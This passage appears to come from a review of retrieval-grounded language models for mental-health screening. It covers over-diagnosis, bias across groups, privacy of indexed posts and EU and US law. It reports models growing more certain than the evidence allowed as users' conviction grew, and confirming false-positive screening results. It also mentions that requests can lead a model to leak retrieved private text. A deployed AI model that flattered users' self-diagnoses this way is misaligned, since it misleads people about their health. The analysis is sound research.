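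The models' replies expressed more certainty than the evidence justified in 9.6% of cases when clinical information accumulated and in 22.2% when only the user's conviction grew. By the fifth message, these rates were 11.8% and 38.2%. The messages in which only conviction grew were longer and mentioned ADHD about six times by the end, compared with once in the other version, so repetition may explain part of the difference.

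The study bears directly on screening, because the main new "evidence" in its second version was a screening result. Qin, Bai and colleagues cite figures suggesting that only 12% to 22% of positive results on a common ADHD questionnaire are correct in primary care. ChatGPT kept the difference between screening and diagnosis clear in 94.3% of the replies where it mattered, Gemini in 88.0% and Doubao in 75.0%. People who took a false positive from one program to a chatbot could therefore have it confirmed, even though they had no other evidence. Retrieval could make this more likely, because someone who asks whether poor concentration means ADHD is likely to get passages about ADHD. *Position* found that current retrieval systems tend to reinforce patients' misconceptions.

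Clinical knowledge can also reduce over-diagnosis, depending on how a system uses it. The diagnostic decision trees in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance* raised the share of diagnoses that were correct in every experiment, but significantly lowered sensitivity in four of six. In their later study of teaching cases, Sarma and colleagues tried a simpler check, in which the model reviewed each pair of its own diagnoses and decided whether both were necessary. The average share of diagnoses that were correct rose from 57% to 64% for GPT-4.1 and from 53% to 63% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no significant loss of sensitivity.

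However, that check can't conclude that a person has no disorder. It needs at least two diagnoses to compare and stops when one is left, so if the model gives a healthy person a single wrong diagnosis, the check won't remove it. A check meant for screening needs to allow "no disorder" as a result at every step.

The corpus must also cover diagnoses other than depression. Adjustment disorder is among the diagnoses closest to ordinary distress. In *Trustworthy AI Psychotherapy* (2025), three of four models had an F1 score below 3% on it, and the fourth reached 40%. The models often labelled it depression, and *MentalBench* found the same confusion. If the corpus covers only depression, it can't help a model tell the two apart when screening someone who has just lost a job.

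The wording of the criteria alone cannot set the threshold for a positive screen. Lin compared language-model raters that ranked people reasonably well, but two raters drawn at random gave opposite verdicts on 40% of participants. Resetting each rater's cut-off using 40 people with known questionnaire scores raised accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement, but one participant in five would still have received a different verdict from a different rater.

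These corrections don't always carry over to new settings. Lin measured each rater's average error in a first set of interviews and subtracted it from that rater's scores in a second set. The typical share of people flagged fell from 51% to 23%, below the 34% who had scored above the questionnaire's cut-off. A service therefore needs labelled cases from the people it screens.

Lin also found that people who talked more were flagged more often than their questionnaire answers predicted. Systems that search a person's history for symptoms may be especially prone to this, because a longer history gives the search more to find.

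### Whose words the corpus describes

A corpus or graph reflects the people who wrote it and the people they wrote about. The DSM is an American manual, and some of the systems in earlier sections took their knowledge from Wikipedia or their examples from Reddit. People who describe distress in terms not found in these sources may be harder to match.

The weak point of a knowledge graph is the step that links a phrase to a clinical term, where the system may drop an unfamiliar expression or match it to the wrong term. The DSM-5 includes a glossary of cultural expressions of distress, such as *kufungisisa* ("thinking too much" in the Shona language of Zimbabwe), but a designer who loads only the diagnostic criteria into the corpus leaves it out.

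Audits have found that models used without retrieval are more accurate for some groups than for others. Zhu and colleagues tested five models, and all of them judged depression more accurately in men than in women, by 5 points for GPT-5 Mini, 9 for GPT-4.1 Mini and 17 for Llama 3. All five were also 3 to 8 points less accurate on depression for non-white than for white participants. On anxiety, the gap by race was 15 points for DeepSeek and zero for GPT-4.1 Mini.

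Only about 120 participants were non-white, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance, and combining every non-white group may hide differences between them. Accuracy also combines missed cases and false alarms into one number. If depression was more common among the women, a model that missed many cases would score worse on women even if its rates of both errors were the same for each sex. Sensitivity and specificity for each group would show whether women faced more false alarms or more missed cases.

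The choice of model can create or reverse a difference between groups. In the interviews that Lin used, women scored slightly higher than men on the questionnaire, but the difference was not statistically significant. Of the language-model raters, 16% scored men higher than women, and 14% produced scores with a significant difference between the two groups.

The open models overrated distress in 40% to 42% of posts from the Reddit forums for women, non-binary people and veterans, but in 27% of posts from the men's forum. The men's forum had the highest share of underrated posts, at 12%.

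Aquilina and colleagues also tested whether knowledge about a community would help, which is the closest any of these audits comes to testing retrieval. They told the open models which community a post came from, asked them to adopt its perspective, and in some runs gave them example posts. Overrating fell in all six communities, but underrating rose. Total error increased for the men's forum, where overrated posts fell from 27% to 24% but underrated posts rose from 12% to 18%. Total error fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the other five communities, although the share of underrated posts in the women's forum rose by 9 points.

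Knowing a community may help even human raters less than one would expect. Insiders' individual ratings matched their community's overall judgement 82.3% of the time, compared with 80.5% for outsiders' ratings. Some groups showed larger gaps. In a random sample of veterans' posts, outsiders saw a request for support in 86.3% of their judgements and insiders in 62.7%, though this difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

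None of these audits compared the same model with and without retrieved clinical text, so they don't show whether retrieval narrows or widens the gaps. Testing this would require a large sample from every group, because even 2,000 people include only 100 with depression if the rate is 5%, which gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. In the meantime, a system could report the share of a person's phrases that it failed to match to any clinical term, and give no verdict when that share is high. Clinicians who work with a community could also add its expressions to the corpus.

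### Storing and searching a person's words

Retrieval creates a privacy risk when a system searches an index of people's own posts, messages or interviews, but these indexes are also the ones that best limit unsupported inferences. Searching the DSM does not create this risk, because the manual contains no patient data.

A system that searches a person's history has to keep the text, cut it into passages and store a vector for each, whereas a program that judges one post can discard it afterwards. The system may also store summaries of the person's mood or triples such as "this user, reports, suicidal thoughts". If the person later deletes a post, these copies remain until somebody removes each one. The vectors also need protection, because someone with access to the embedding model can sometimes reconstruct much of a short text from its vector.

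Retrieved text can leak in several ways. It sits in the model's prompt, so a cleverly worded request may get the model to repeat it. If one index holds many people's words, a search about one person can return another's. Some systems do this by design, such as the retrieval system Wysa's researchers tested, which put similar messages from other users in the prompt as labelled examples. A model asked to quote its evidence could then quote another user's message. If an outside company runs the model, every prompt sends part of someone's history to that company.

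Retrieval can reduce this last exposure, because the prompt needs only a few relevant posts. The reduction may be small for a full questionnaire, though. The system built by Ravenda and colleagues typically retrieved 9 to 20 posts for each of 21 items. If no post were retrieved for more than one item, the total would be 189 to 420 posts, which could be a Reddit user's whole history.

Telling the model not to reveal private text is weak protection, because the text is still in the prompt. It is safer for ordinary software to restrict the search to one person's records before the model sees anything. Designers can replace real messages with invented examples, and a service can delete the index once the assessment is over. But a clinician or the person screened may later need the quotations to check or dispute the result, so keeping only the quotations that the report used, with their dates,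 would be a reasonable compromise.

Grounding also makes it easier to screen people who never asked to be screened. An employer or insurer with a copy of someone's public posts could search ten years of them for "recurrent thoughts of death" in seconds. The person may have written those posts for sympathetic strangers on a support forum. Most flags are wrong when a condition is uncommon, so screening the general public would mainly create false health records about people who are well.

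A person's words also describe other people. A graph built from the house-call post could include the husband as an entity, linked to misery and isolation. He did not write the post, could not have agreed to be included, and would have no reason to suspect that the record existed.

Asking for consent is simple in a clinic if the request is specific. Patients might agree to let a program read an intake form but not years of messages, or to the search but not to permanent storage. They also need to know who will see a flag and what will happen next. A platform could ask its users for consent in the same way, but it could not ask the friends and relatives they write about.

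### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to information about a person's mental health. An organisation may use it only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or care by a professional bound by secrecy. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly. A program that infers depression from posts about sleep therefore probably handles health data, even if the writer never mentions illness. Another exception covers data that people have clearly made public themselves, but it arguably doesn't cover a conclusion that someone is depressed drawn from their public posts about bad nights.

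The GDPR also lets people obtain a copy of their data, correct it and, in many cases, have it deleted. Deletion should include the copies in a search index. The regulation restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. When such a decision is allowed because the person consented, they can give their own view, contest the outcome and ask for a human to step in.

A screening service may still fall under these rules if the person who reviews the program's verdicts routinely approves them. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the organisation that receives it relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a depression flag that staff nearly always follow.

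Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as a voice or a face. It would therefore probably cover an employer that inferred sadness from the timing of employees' speech, but not a school that used a language model to infer emotions from pupils' essays.

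The Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. The developer must then design the system so that human overseers can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also recommended telling professionals about missing or unexpected patient data. A list of symptoms marked "not stated" would help meet that recommendation.

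The CORA study suggests that being able to review the sources is not enough protection. The physicians could read the cited passages and still gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so an app that tells its users they may be depressed cannot rely on it.

In the US, a 2025 Utah law restricts how companies that run mental-health chatbots may use or sell users' messages. A Nevada law from the same year bars public schools from using AI to do the mental-health work of counsellors and psychologists.

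Illinois went further in August 2025, when it barred licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions independently or detect clients' emotions or mental states. A therapist there could presumably still use a retrieval system to look up the DSM criteria for depression. But the law appears to bar therapists from using a system that detects low mood from a client's session transcript, however well the system cites its evidence.
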